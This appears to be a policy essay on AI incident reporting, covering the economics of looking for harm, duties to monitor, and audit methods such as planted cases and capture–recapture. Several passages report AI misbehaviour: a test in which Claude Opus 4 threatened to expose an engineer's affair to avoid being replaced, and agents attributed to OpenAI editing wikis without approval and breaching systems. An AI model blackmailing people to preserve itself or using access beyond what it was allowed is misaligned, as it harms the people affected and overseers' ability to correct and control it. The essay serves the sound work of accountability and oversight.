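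The drawback of a public threshold is that companies know how much harm they can cause without reporting it. If the smallest reportable relative risk is 1.1, a system with a relative risk of 1.09 can cause 90 extra illnesses a year among 10 million users indefinitely. The regulator could require providers to submit their counts every quarter, even if they hadn't crossed the threshold. It could then combine the counts from several providers and apply a stricter threshold of its own if it had reason to.

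## Whether an organisation must look for harm

If a company never calculates a figure, such as the hiring company's rejection rates by age, it can't detect that the figure has crossed a threshold. Critics of duties triggered by awareness of harm argue that these duties encourage companies not to calculate such figures.

### The argument that ignorance pays

The argument has three premises:

1. Reporting a harm is costly for the company.
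2. Only a company that is aware of a harm has to report it.
3. Looking for harm makes a company aware of it.

If all three are true, a company that looks for harm risks a cost it could avoid by not looking. It may still look, because finding a fault early also has benefits, so its decision depends on how large the cost and the benefits are.

Suppose the provider of the chest-pain tool could match its scores with hospital records. The check would cost €0.1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a harm. Finding one would bring the provider €2 million of private benefit, because it could fix the tool before more customers left. But the provider would then have to report the harm, which would cost it €5 million in lawsuits, lost sales and staff time. On average, looking would bring it

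−0.1 + 10% × (2 − 5) = −€0.4 million

In this example, the reporting duty is the only reason the provider doesn't look. Without it, looking would gain the provider an average of −0.1 + 10% × 2 = €0.1 million. If an undetected fault would cost patients €20 million, checking for a fault and repairing any found would save them an average of 10% × 20 = €2 million, far more than the provider saves by not looking.

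A fine for not looking could persuade the provider to look. If the regulator fines one in five companies that fail to look, the fine must exceed €2 million, because a one-in-five chance of paying €2 million costs €0.4 million on average.

The example assumes that the provider gains nothing from a check that finds no harm, and that nobody else would ever discover the harm. These assumptions strengthen the provider's incentive not to look, but both are often false.

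### What the economics of disclosure adds

Requiring sellers to publish test results can discourage them from testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, consider a seller who can test a product for free, while buyers can't see whether the seller has done so. If publishing the result is voluntary, buyers take silence as a bad sign, since anyone with a good result would publish it. The seller therefore tests and publishes. If the law makes every seller who tests publish the result, buyers can believe that a silent, law-abiding seller didn't test, and the seller may prefer not to.

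*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) presents a model in which testing a product costs some firms more than others. Buyers can't tell whether a firm that discloses nothing got a bad result or never tested, so when disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and hide bad ones. When disclosure is mandatory, firms can't hide bad results, so testing is worth less to them and fewer firms pay for it.

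In the model, a firm still has some reason to investigate its product's risk even under mandatory disclosure, because knowing the risk lets it set a better price. But it usually gains less from knowing than society does, and exactly half as much if demand falls linearly as the price rises.

Either rule can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers the bad test results that firms would otherwise hide, while voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test, so buyers see more good results. That second advantage matters little for many AI systems, because the people at risk aren't the buyers. An applicant rejected by a hiring model can't choose which software the employer uses, however many good results the provider publishes.

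Polinsky and Shavell also find that the two rules are equivalent if firms must compensate everyone they harm, whether or not they were careless. Buyers then have no reason to care about the risk. But victims must prove their cases to be compensated, and hardly any of the 60 heart-attack patients could.

*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) models a regulator that catches only some of the firms that hide results. Tougher enforcement makes firms hide less but also search less, and it can leave society worse off even when the extra enforcement costs nothing. In this model, firms are fined for hiding a result but not for failing to look, so the finding is a reason to enforce a duty to look alongside the duty to disclose.

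These results depend on what each side knows at the start. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) explains that earlier work found mandatory disclosure ideal when seller and buyer begin equally well informed, but that this no longer holds when the seller already knows more. AI providers nearly always know more than their buyers at the start.

### Why higher fines may not help

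Raising the fine for causing harm does not always make companies look for it. Arlen (1994) showed why in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. In her model, companies are liable for their employees' crimes. Monitoring reduces a company's fines by deterring some crimes, but it also increases them by producing evidence of the crimes that still happen.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give an example:

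| | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | 5 | 3 |
| Chance that the authorities detect each one | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 |
| Fines the company can expect | 1 | 1.5 |

Monitoring prevents two offences, but it raises the company's expected fines by half, and the company must also pay for the monitoring. Doubling the fine doubles the expected fines both with and without monitoring, which makes monitoring even less attractive. But if only companies that failed to monitor are fined, the company can expect one fine if it doesn't monitor and none if it does. It will then monitor as long as the fine exceeds the cost of monitoring.

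Unlike employees, AI systems don't behave better because someone might catch them, so monitoring helps only if the provider repairs the faults it finds. A provider that can repair faults quickly therefore gains more from monitoring than one whose past mistakes are already in logs that a lawyer could request.

Hamdani and Klement reach a similar conclusion about professional firms, such as accounting firms. They show that a penalty harsh enough to destroy the firm might discourage monitoring, even though it is supposed to make everyone vigilant.

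Regulators could also set a lower penalty for those who report harm themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) describes a scheme in which people who have done something harmful can confess and pay a fixed sum, or keep quiet and risk paying a larger one. If the fine is €10 million and the chance of being caught is one in five, keeping quiet costs €2 million on average. A regulator that sets the penalty for confessing at €2 million, or slightly less, gets reports without weakening deterrence and saves the cost of investigating those who confess.

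The model assumes that people know what they have done. Kaplow and Shavell concede that some don't, and mention a firm that doesn't know that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. But their scheme wouldn't reward such ignorance if the €10 million fine also applied to ignorant firms. A firm that caused a harm would then expect to pay €2 million whether it looked or not, so it would gain nothing by not looking. A firm gains from ignorance only when the law accepts it as a defence, as it does when a duty applies only once the firm is aware of the harm.

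### What each remedy would have to achieve

The example of the chest-pain tool can be used to compare three remedies, each applied alone:

| Remedy | What changes for the provider | What would make it look |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to monitor | It risks a fine for not looking, whether or not there was a harm | A fine above €2 million |
| Constructive knowledge | It risks a fine for not reporting, but only if there was a harm | A fine above €20 million |
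| Protection for those who report | Reporting costs less than €5 million | Reporting costs below €1 million |

The first two rows assume that the regulator catches one violation in five. The fine under constructive knowledge must be ten times as high because only one provider in ten has a harm to report, and the others can skip the check without being fined.

### A separate duty to monitor

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring, which means actively and systematically collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's lifetime, following a written plan. Like the reporting duty in Article 73, this duty has no practical effect before December 2027. A provider without a monitoring system could then be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, because the Act requires such a system as part of quality management.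 A fine of that size would be more than enough to deter the chest-pain provider if the regulator caught one violation in five.

Polinsky and Shavell write that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should make them disclose everything they find, because disclosure could no longer discourage investigation. But governments rarely know enough to control investigation this well. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test the brakes with a rider weighing 150 pounds (68 kg), but they don't require tests with a heavier rider or tests of how long the brake cables last. A company can follow such rules without learning about problems that the required tests don't cover.

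Article 72 has this kind of gap. Its stated purpose is to let providers check that their systems still meet the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. A provider of a hiring model could therefore monitor how well the model predicts employers' choices and never examine what happens to the people it rejects. The hospital software that underrated Black patients' needs would have passed a similar check. A monitoring plan should have to name the harms the provider will look for and the groups it will compare.

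Measure 3.5 of the EU's Code of Practice sets out post-market monitoring for the most capable general-purpose models. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes the measure as a list of methods that companies may use, including watching public forums and social media for patterns of use. A company using that method could have found the AI agents' messages on the German wiki. But if companies may choose their methods, they can pick the ones least likely to find anything embarrassing.

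The Code does make companies use information about near misses, which the Act never mentions. Hennis points out that near misses can oblige a company to reassess its whole safety framework or update its report on a model. The company must also consider them when it searches for new risks. This is useful because a company can learn from near misses without having to report a harm, so it has less reason to avoid looking for them. But the Code's safety chapter deals mainly with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and a chatbot that costs each customer three euros is far outside its scope.

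Even a vague duty to monitor is probably better than none. Arlen and Kraakman argue that a vague duty will produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none. But companies may do too little if courts ask for too little, or waste money if courts ask for too much. The risk of waste is greatest for small providers, for whom a €100,000 check may be a large part of a year's income. Article 72 allows for this by requiring monitoring in proportion to the technology and its risks.

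### "Should have known"

Under constructive knowledge, an organisation counts as aware of what it should have known, so it cannot avoid a duty to report known harm by refusing to look. The Irish regulator's decision against Twitter applied this reasoning to information that one company was too slow to pass to another. The reasoning is harder to apply to a fact that nobody has discovered.

In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice considered when an online marketplace is aware of illegal sales. L'Oréal had complained that eBay sellers were offering counterfeit cosmetics and free samples not meant for sale. EU law protected eBay from liability for its users' listings unless it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. The Court held that eBay would lose this protection if it knew facts from which a "diligent economic operator" should have recognised the illegality, whether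 it learned them from its own investigation or from a complaint. A vague complaint might not be enough.

This test would work well for an AI provider that already has the evidence. If the hiring company had received the monthly rejection figures and ignored them, a diligent operator would have noticed the gap by June. But the test applies only to facts the company already knows, not to facts a diligent operator would have looked for. EU law also forbids governments to impose a general duty on such platforms to monitor their users' content. A provider that never collected applicants' ages could pass the test easily.

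The judgment also gave platforms a reason not to investigate, since what they found could make them liable. The EU later addressed this worry in Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. Under this article, a platform doesn't lose its protection from liability merely because it searches for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith, but it still has to act on any it finds.

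American negligence law can also hold a company liable for failing to obtain information that a careful company would have obtained. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Radio broadcasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the appeals court judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable even though most tug owners didn't supply radios. He reasoned that a radio was cheap and that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

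This matters for AI because few companies yet compare what happens to people assessed with and without their systems. If courts asked only what is normal in the industry, a company could defend its ignorance by showing that other companies don't check either. Under Hand's approach, courts would compare the cost of a check with the harm it might prevent. A check would have cost the chest-pain provider €0.1 million and saved patients €2 million on average, so the provider should have checked.

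The objection to constructive knowledge is that hindsight makes every missed check look cheap and obvious. A company can imagine hundreds of possible harms but can't look for all of them at €0.1 million each. A court that knows which one occurred can easily say the company should have looked for it. A monitoring plan filed in advance would protect a careful company from this hindsight, because the court could ask whether the plan was reasonable when the company wrote it.

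### Wilful blindness

Courts already treat some people who avoid knowledge as if they had it. The leading American case is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). SEB had an American patent on a deep fryer with a cool outer shell. A Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong, where they carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patent, without mentioning that it had copied SEB's fryer.

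The Supreme Court held that the subsidiary was wilfully blind, which counted as knowledge. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so ignoring a known risk isn't enough.

The chest-pain provider wouldn't meet the first condition, because it thinks there is only a 10% chance of harm. Declining to pay for a check might not meet the second either, since doing nothing is different from keeping information from a lawyer. Wilful blindness therefore doesn't cover ordinary cases of ignorance. It would apply to a company that has seen most of the evidence, such as the hiring company if its managers believed the May figures and ordered the analyst to stop before the June figures arrived.

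A lower standard would catch more companies, including many innocent ones. Every provider of a medical tool knows that its tool could cause harm. If knowing this and failing to do a check counted as awareness of harm, almost every provider would be in breach all the time. The high standard makes sense for a finding of guilt, and weaker cases are better left to a duty to monitor.

### Protecting those who report

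Regulators can also make reporting less costly. The Code of Practice states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis thinks this was meant for ambiguous cases, in which a company might otherwise argue that an event falls below the threshold. But most of the €5 million in the example comes from customers and courts, which the statement doesn't bind. The chest-pain provider would look for harm only if protection removed more than €4 million of that cost.

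Some American rules offer more protection. Lawyers can't use any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator normally records a violation but imposes no penalty. The ten days run from the violation, or from when the pilot became aware of it or should have. This protection for pilots doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

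Protecting a report can hurt victims who need it to prove their case, especially when the harm is statistical, because the company's comparison of users and non-users may be the only evidence. A reasonable compromise would prevent claimants from using the report itself as an admission but let them obtain the underlying data. Companies that report would still face more legal risk than under full secrecy, so the compromise would need to accompany a duty to monitor.

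By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had passed laws protecting companies' internal environmental audits, and many of these laws kept the audits out of court. Arlen and Kraakman consider the laws flawed because they don't give companies the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report. Their alternative is to keep a company liable but reduce its penalty if it does all three. That company would still pay the cost of the harm divided by the chance of detection, or €2 million for a €1 million harm that the authorities detect half the time. A company that failed to monitor or report would pay more.

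There is some evidence that leniency needs the threat of inspection to encourage disclosure. Short and Toffel (2008) studied a federal programme that reduced penalties for American facilities that disclosed their own environmental violations. They found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if disclosure gave them immunity from prosecution.

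### Whistleblowers

Hiding a harm is riskier for a company when its employees can report it. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower protections have covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks at frontier developers, and requires the large developers to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports.

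Whistleblowers can reveal that managers hid or cancelled a study, but not what a study would have found if nobody carried it out. SB 53 also focuses on catastrophic danger, so an employee who discovered that a chatbot was making many users slightly more depressed might have to rely on other laws.

Whistleblower protection, like a reporting duty, may also discourage companies from commissioning research, because any researcher could lawfully give a worrying study to the authorities. A duty to monitor would make whistleblowing more useful, because cancelling the research would itself be a breach that employees could report.

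### Meta's research on its users

The best-documented accusation of deliberate ignorance concerns Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In September 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* published internal documents copied by a former employee, Frances Haugen. According to one slide, Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure referred only to girls who already had such problems. It also said that on eleven of the twelve issues in the study, girls who were struggling were more likely to find that Instagram helped than that it hurt.

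In that episode, Meta looked for harm and suffered when the results leaked. Later accusations concern its reaction to the leak. Documents that current and former employees gave to Congress in 2025 describe new rules for research on sensitive subjects, which Meta introduced about six weeks after the leak became public. Under these rules, researchers could involve lawyers, so that their work might stay confidential, or describe their findings more vaguely. Two former researchers told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Meta had suppressed evidence of harm to children in virtual reality. Meta said the documents had been selected to create a false story, and that its virtual-reality division had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since 2022.

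American school districts that are suing Meta make another accusation. According to a court filing that Reuters reported in November 2025, Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen in 2020 on a study called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The filing alleges that Meta then ended the project and dismissed the results as tainted by media coverage, although some of its researchers believed them. One compared keeping quiet about the results to the behaviour of tobacco companies.

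Meta replied that the study was flawed because people who believed Facebook was bad for them would expect to feel better without it. This is a real weakness, since participants know whether they have stopped using Facebook, whereas patients in a drug trial may not know whether they are taking a placebo. But it is a better reason to design another study than to abandon the subject.

The courts have decided only parts of this dispute:

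- In October 2025, a judge in Washington, DC found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers in order to reduce its liability. The ruling was about whether Meta could keep that advice confidential. Meta said the discussions were routine and nobody had deleted any findings.
- In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law and set penalties of $375 million.
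- The same month, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who said their products had damaged her mental health. It awarded her $6 million in total.

Meta disputed both verdicts. Neither jury had to decide whether Meta stopped research to avoid knowing about harm, so the judge's ruling is the closest a court has come to supporting that accusation.

This evidence strongly supports the premise that finding harm has bad consequences for an organisation. It gives weaker support to the claim that *reporting duties* cause ignorance, because no law gave Meta a fixed number of days to report what Project Mercury found. The consequences Meta feared came from journalists, politicians and people suing it, and would remain if duties triggered by awareness were abolished.

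Meta also took part in a published study very similar to Project Mercury. Before the 2020 US election, it worked with outside academics who paid some users to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Allcott and colleagues, who included Meta employees, reported in 2025 that leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by a small but measurable 0.06 standard deviations. Meta had agreed in advance that it couldn't veto the academics' conclusions. The contrast between the two studies suggests that who controls publication matters as much as whether a company looks for harm.

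In the EU, Meta can no longer choose not to look for harm, because the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess each year the risks their services pose, including risks to children and to people's mental well-being.

### Why some companies look anyway

Some AI companies search for problems and publish what they find without any legal duty to do so. OpenAI estimated how many of its users show signs of distress and helped run the study of heavy ChatGPT use. In May 2025, Anthropic published the results of a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced.

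One reason to look for harm is that other people may find it first. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the chest-pain tool is harmful. If it is and the provider doesn't look, outside researchers discover the harm half the time, which costs the provider €10 million. Not looking then costs an average of 10% × 50% × €10 million = €0.5 million. If looking would avoid that cost, it becomes the cheaper choice. Outside research therefore encourages companies to look harder for harm, and a regulator could support such research by giving researchers access to data.

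Companies also benefit when a check finds no harm. If a hospital would pay enough extra for a tool that had passed the check to increase the provider's sales by more than about €0.45 million, looking for harm would be worthwhile despite the reporting duty. A company that markets itself on safety has even more to gain, and it may lose researchers if it hides what they find.

These examples fit the economic models better than they first appear to. OpenAI published its estimate of distress when it announced that its chatbot now handled such conversations better. Anthropic's finding was unflattering, but it came from a test in which nobody was hurt, so publishing it was unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. Neither company had to name a victim or admit that its product had probably injured someone. The examples are good evidence that companies will look for problems they can present as research or progress,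 but weaker evidence that they will look for injuries.

OpenAI's report to the Commission about the German wiki may be a better counterexample. Hennis (2026) argues in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that the episode doesn't seem to meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, because nobody died, no infrastructure failed and the damage to a dormant website was slight. OpenAI reported it anyway, but neither OpenAI nor the Commission has made the date of the report public. If OpenAI filed it before the journalists called, it reported a harm that the law probably didn't require it to report, but if it filed afterwards, it had little left to lose by reporting.

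## How to audit detection and the date of awareness

Outsiders can't tell when OpenAI reported the German wiki episode to the Commission, or when it first knew about it. An auditor with access to the company's records probably could. The auditor would need to ask three questions:

- Was the stated date of awareness true?
- Could the company's detection system have found the harm?
- Did the company find and report all its incidents, or only some of them?

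A company can do well on one question and badly on the others. For example, a company whose detectors never find anything will record no false dates of awareness.

### Was the date true?

To check the date of awareness, the auditor samples reported incidents and traces each one back through support tickets, messages, automated alerts and meeting notes. The aim is to find the first person who knew about the incident and whose knowledge counts under the law. Automatic timestamps are better evidence than dates typed into a form.

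Suppose the company behind the chest-pain tool reports one heart attack and gives 30 March as its date of awareness. The auditor finds this history:

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has a heart attack | 24 February | |
| A support agent logs a call about it | 2 March | 6 |
| An analyst connects the call with a faulty update | 9 March | 7 |
| The head of compliance hears about it | 30 March | 21 |
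| The company reports it | 10 April | 11 |

Counting from the date the company gave for becoming aware, the report was four days early. If any employee's knowledge counts, the company became aware on 9 March and reported 17 days late. The longest delay came after the analyst understood the problem, so a better detector would not have helped much.

An auditor who averages the delays between awareness and reporting must include incidents that the company knows about but has not reported. Suppose the company learns of ten incidents on 1 June, reports five of them within ten days and has still not reported the other five at the end of August. An average of only the reported incidents would be ten days or less, and would leave out the five that have gone unreported for three months.

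The date of awareness is easier to audit if the law defines awareness by what the company received. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The reporting deadline runs from *notice*, which NHTSA's order defines more broadly than knowledge. A company has notice when it receives information about a crash from any source and in any form, including a customer's complaint or a news story, even if it has not verified the facts. An auditor therefore has to find out when the company received the information, without having to establish when anyone believed it.

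In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's compliance with this order. Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. For most of them, the order required a report within one or five days of the company receiving notice. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Opening an inquiry does not establish a violation. If the cars sent the crash data to Tesla's servers and the fault kept it from the staff, Tesla arguably had notice when the data arrived. If the cars never sent the data, Tesla may have had no notice until much later. An auditor should be able to tell from the server logs which happened.

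A weakness of NHTSA's definition is that a carmaker whose vehicles send no data after a crash receives less information and so has less to report. NHTSA warns against using the number of reports to compare manufacturers.

### Could the system have found the harm?

An auditor can test a detection system by reapplying its alarm threshold to archived data. If the hiring company had promised to test its rejection rates every month at the 5% level, a rerun should raise an alarm for April, when the model rejected 324 of the 500 older applicants. If the company says its first alarm came in June, either nobody ran the April test or somebody ignored the result.

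The auditor needs the data as they stood at the time. If someone later reclassified six of April's rejections as withdrawn applications, the count would fall to 318. The chance of a gap that large by luck would then be about 12%, so rerunning the test would raise no alarm. Companies should therefore save a dated copy of the figures each time they run a test.

OpenAI has described a similar exercise. According to Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, OpenAI was not monitoring its models' written reasoning during the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says such monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the attack. This is useful evidence that the harm was detectable, but OpenAI already knew which week to check. An auditor would also run the monitor on ordinary weeks, because staff might have ignored its warning if it raised hundreds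 of false alarms a day.

An auditor can use archived data to test only for harms that have already occurred. To test for others, the auditor can plant cases. American airports do this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and recording whether the screener notices. They also use undercover testers, who got mock weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to results leaked in 2015.

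For a chatbot, the auditor could write 50 conversations in which a user describes a plan for suicide, some openly and some indirectly, and mix them in with real ones. If the detector flags 45, it has found 90% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 97%. The auditor should also check how long it takes a reviewer to open each flag, since detection is of little use if nobody reads the flags. The reviewers should not know which cases are planted, but someone must be able to stop them from calling an ambulance in response to one. The company must remove the planted cases before it calculates any rate of harm.

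A statistical harm needs a different kind of planted case. The auditor can copy a year of records from the chest-pain tool, add enough heart attacks to raise the relative risk to 1.5, and give the altered copy to the company's monitoring software. With 12,500 patients, a well-designed test has an 80% chance of detecting a harm of this size, so a single miss proves little. If the auditor makes 100 altered copies with different random additions, the software should raise an alarm for about 80 of them. If it raises an alarm for only 40, the software's test is much weaker than it should be.

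Planted cases test only for the harms the auditor thought of. A company that detects every planted case of self-harm may still have no way to notice that its chatbot gives bad advice about epilepsy drugs. Companies may also learn what the test cases look like and tune their detectors to them, so an auditor should write new ones for each audit.

### Were the findings complete?

A company can report on time and still leave out the most important fact. On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. Cruise did not mention the dragging in its first reports to NHTSA. According to an investigation Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees knew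 about it before the company met regulators the day after the crash.

Cruise paid three penalties in 2024: $1.5 million to NHTSA, a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report, and $112,500 to California's public utilities regulator. An auditor would have found little wrong with the dates, but would have found the report's omission in minutes by comparing the report with the car's video.

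Finding incidents that a company never reported is harder. The auditor can have independent reviewers reread a random sample of the complaints that the company closed without treating them as incidents. Suppose the company closed 100,000 such complaints last year, and the reviewers decide that 3 out of a sample of 300 should have been reported. The estimate is then 1%, or about 1,000 missed incidents, with a 95% confidence interval from about 200 to 2,900. If the reviewers find none, the upper 95% confidence limit is still about 1,000 (by the rule of three).

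An auditor needs a random sample to estimate the total number of problems, but a targeted search finds more of them for the same effort. OpenAI describes on its alignment blog using AI models to search old ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood worsened. It found that conversations with these signs were about twice as likely to contain misbehaviour by the chatbot. The search covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their data, so an auditor would need another way to check everyone else's conversations.

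### Estimating how many incidents nobody logged

Some incidents never produce a complaint. *Capture–recapture*, a method that biologists developed to count fish and birds, can estimate how many by comparing two lists of incidents. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later catches a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch roughly equals the share of the whole population that the biologist marked.

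Suppose a provider logged 60 incidents last year, outsiders such as journalists and researchers found 40, and 20 incidents appear on both lists. The provider had therefore logged half of the outsiders' incidents. If it logged half of all the others as well, its 60 incidents are half of the total:

total = (provider's list × outsiders' list) / overlap = (60 × 40) / 20 = 120

The two lists together contain 80 different incidents, so about 40 of the estimated 120 are on neither. The estimate is rough because the overlap is small. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 90 to 146 for the total.

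The method assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that the provider is no more and no less likely to log an incident because outsiders found it. This is often false. The effect on the estimate depends on how the assumption fails:

| Problem | Overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The provider logs incidents because outsiders told it about them | Too large | Too low |
| Some incidents are conspicuous, so both sides find them | Too large | Too low |
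| The provider settles some claims in secret, so outsiders don't hear of them | Too small | Too high |
| The auditor fails to see that two descriptions refer to the same incident | Too small | Too high |

These errors can be large. If the provider learned of 10 of the 20 shared incidents only from journalists, its own detection found 50 incidents, 10 of which are on the outsiders' list, and the estimate becomes 50 × 40 / 10 = 200.

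Conspicuous incidents can have just as strong an effect. Suppose there were really 200 incidents, 50 of them conspicuous and 150 quiet:

| | Total | Provider found | Outsiders found | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 50 | 36 | 25 | 18 |
| Quiet | 150 | 24 | 15 | 2.4 |
| All | 200 | 60 | 40 | 20.4 |

The totals are almost the same as in the first example, so the formula again gives about 120 incidents and misses 80. Applying it to each group separately gives the right answer, but the estimate for the quiet group is very uncertain because it rests on two or three shared incidents. With a third list, perhaps from hospitals or insurers, the auditor could test for some kinds of dependence.

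For AI incidents, the estimate will usually be too low, because the incidents journalists notice are also the hardest for companies to miss. An estimate of 120 therefore suggests that the provider missed at least half of its incidents. The auditor should still check the matching carefully. If 5 more of the outsiders' incidents were already in the log under other names, the overlap would be 25 and the estimate would fall to 96.

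A provider could also manipulate the result by copying the outsiders' 20 other incidents into its log before the audit. The log would then contain 80 incidents, with an overlap of 40, so the estimated total would be 80 and the log would appear complete. The auditor should therefore copy the log before anyone at the company sees the outsiders' list, and check when staff created each entry.

Capture–recapture does not work for statistical harm, because nobody can put individual cases on either list. It would not have found the 118 extra rejections of older applicants. For those, the auditor has to rely on reruns and planted data.

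### Wikimedia and the agents

On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, published one outsider's list of activity by AI agents that it believes OpenAI operated (Greig, 2026). According to the report, the agents edited wikis without the approval that bots need, tried unsuccessfully to misuse a public note-taking tool, and sent millions of automated requests. The Foundation thinks these requests may have contributed to the partial failure of one of its services in May.

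The direct damage seems to have been small. Almost all the edits were tests on pages that ordinary readers don't see, and Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data. The foundation complained mainly about the work of finding and tracing the activity.

Wikimedia started its investigation because of press reports about agents on other websites. The public learned of a possible link 145 days after the 13 May outage. If an organisation with its own security team needed press reports to start looking, the owner of a small website would probably never notice. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) and Fortune (2026) describe volunteers finding further sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. But the volunteers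 began with clues from the German wiki, so they were most likely to find sites where agents behaved similarly.

Wikimedia attributes the activity to OpenAI. According to Januschewsky, OpenAI has not confirmed this and says it is analysing the activity with the foundation. OpenAI has also been unable to verify that its agents contributed to the outage.

An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could settle much of this. Wikimedia has published a list of the edits, and wikis record the time of each one. The auditor could look for matching traffic in OpenAI's logs and then for any alert or message about it:

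| What the auditor finds | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Matching traffic, and a message about it from June | OpenAI probably knew in June |
| Matching traffic, but no alert or message | OpenAI's agents did it, and its detection missed them |
| No matching traffic | Wikimedia is mistaken, or OpenAI's logs are incomplete |

The auditor could do the same for every site on the volunteers' lists. The auditor could also compare those lists with OpenAI's internal list, as it stood before the first press report on 4 September, and estimate from the overlap how many sites nobody has found, a method called capture–recapture. OpenAI and the volunteers would first have to agree on what to count, because thousands of messages on one wiki could be counted as one incident or as thousands.

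### Drug-safety inspections and Roche

Drug regulators already carry out audits of this kind. Every company that sells medicines in the EU must keep a *pharmacovigilance system master file*, which describes where the company's safety information comes from, which computer systems handle it, who is responsible and how often reports are late. The company must provide a copy within seven days if a regulator asks. It must also audit its system regularly and note the main findings in the file. It may remove a note only after fixing the problem.

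The company must also appoint a *qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance*, who lives and works in the EU and is permanently available to regulators. This person oversees the safety system and needs enough authority to change it. A similar role at an AI provider would simplify attribution, since a regulator would at least know whom to ask, but other employees' knowledge should still count.

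National inspectors visit drug companies routinely or because they suspect a problem, sometimes without warning. In 2012, British inspectors found that the Swiss company Roche had about 80,000 reports that nobody had assessed as possible side effects. The reports came from a support programme for American patients and went back to 1997. They included 15,161 deaths, although many of the patients were seriously ill and the medicines may not have caused their deaths.

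The European Medicines Agency had Roche assess the backlog and reviewed the results for 19 medicines. In 2013, it concluded that the missing reports did not change the balance of benefits and risks for any of them. The European Commission, which could have fined Roche, closed its case in 2017 without doing so.

The missing reports may not have mattered, but nobody could have known that before someone read them. The case also shows why an auditor should start from the places where information enters a company. An auditor who checked only the cases in Roche's safety database might have found every one complete and on time. At an AI provider, the people who receive this information include the sales team, the staff who help large customers, and contractors who review conversations.

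### What exists for AI in December 2026

The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of the most capable models received extra questions about Article 55, which includes their duty to report serious incidents. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models. Reports from these channels could supply the second list of incidents that a capture–recapture estimate needs.

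By October, the EU AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, reports that the Office sent them after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Commission has since asked for more detail. According to Uuk, it wants to know how many incidents there were, how they affected the EU, how the companies changed their safety practices, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

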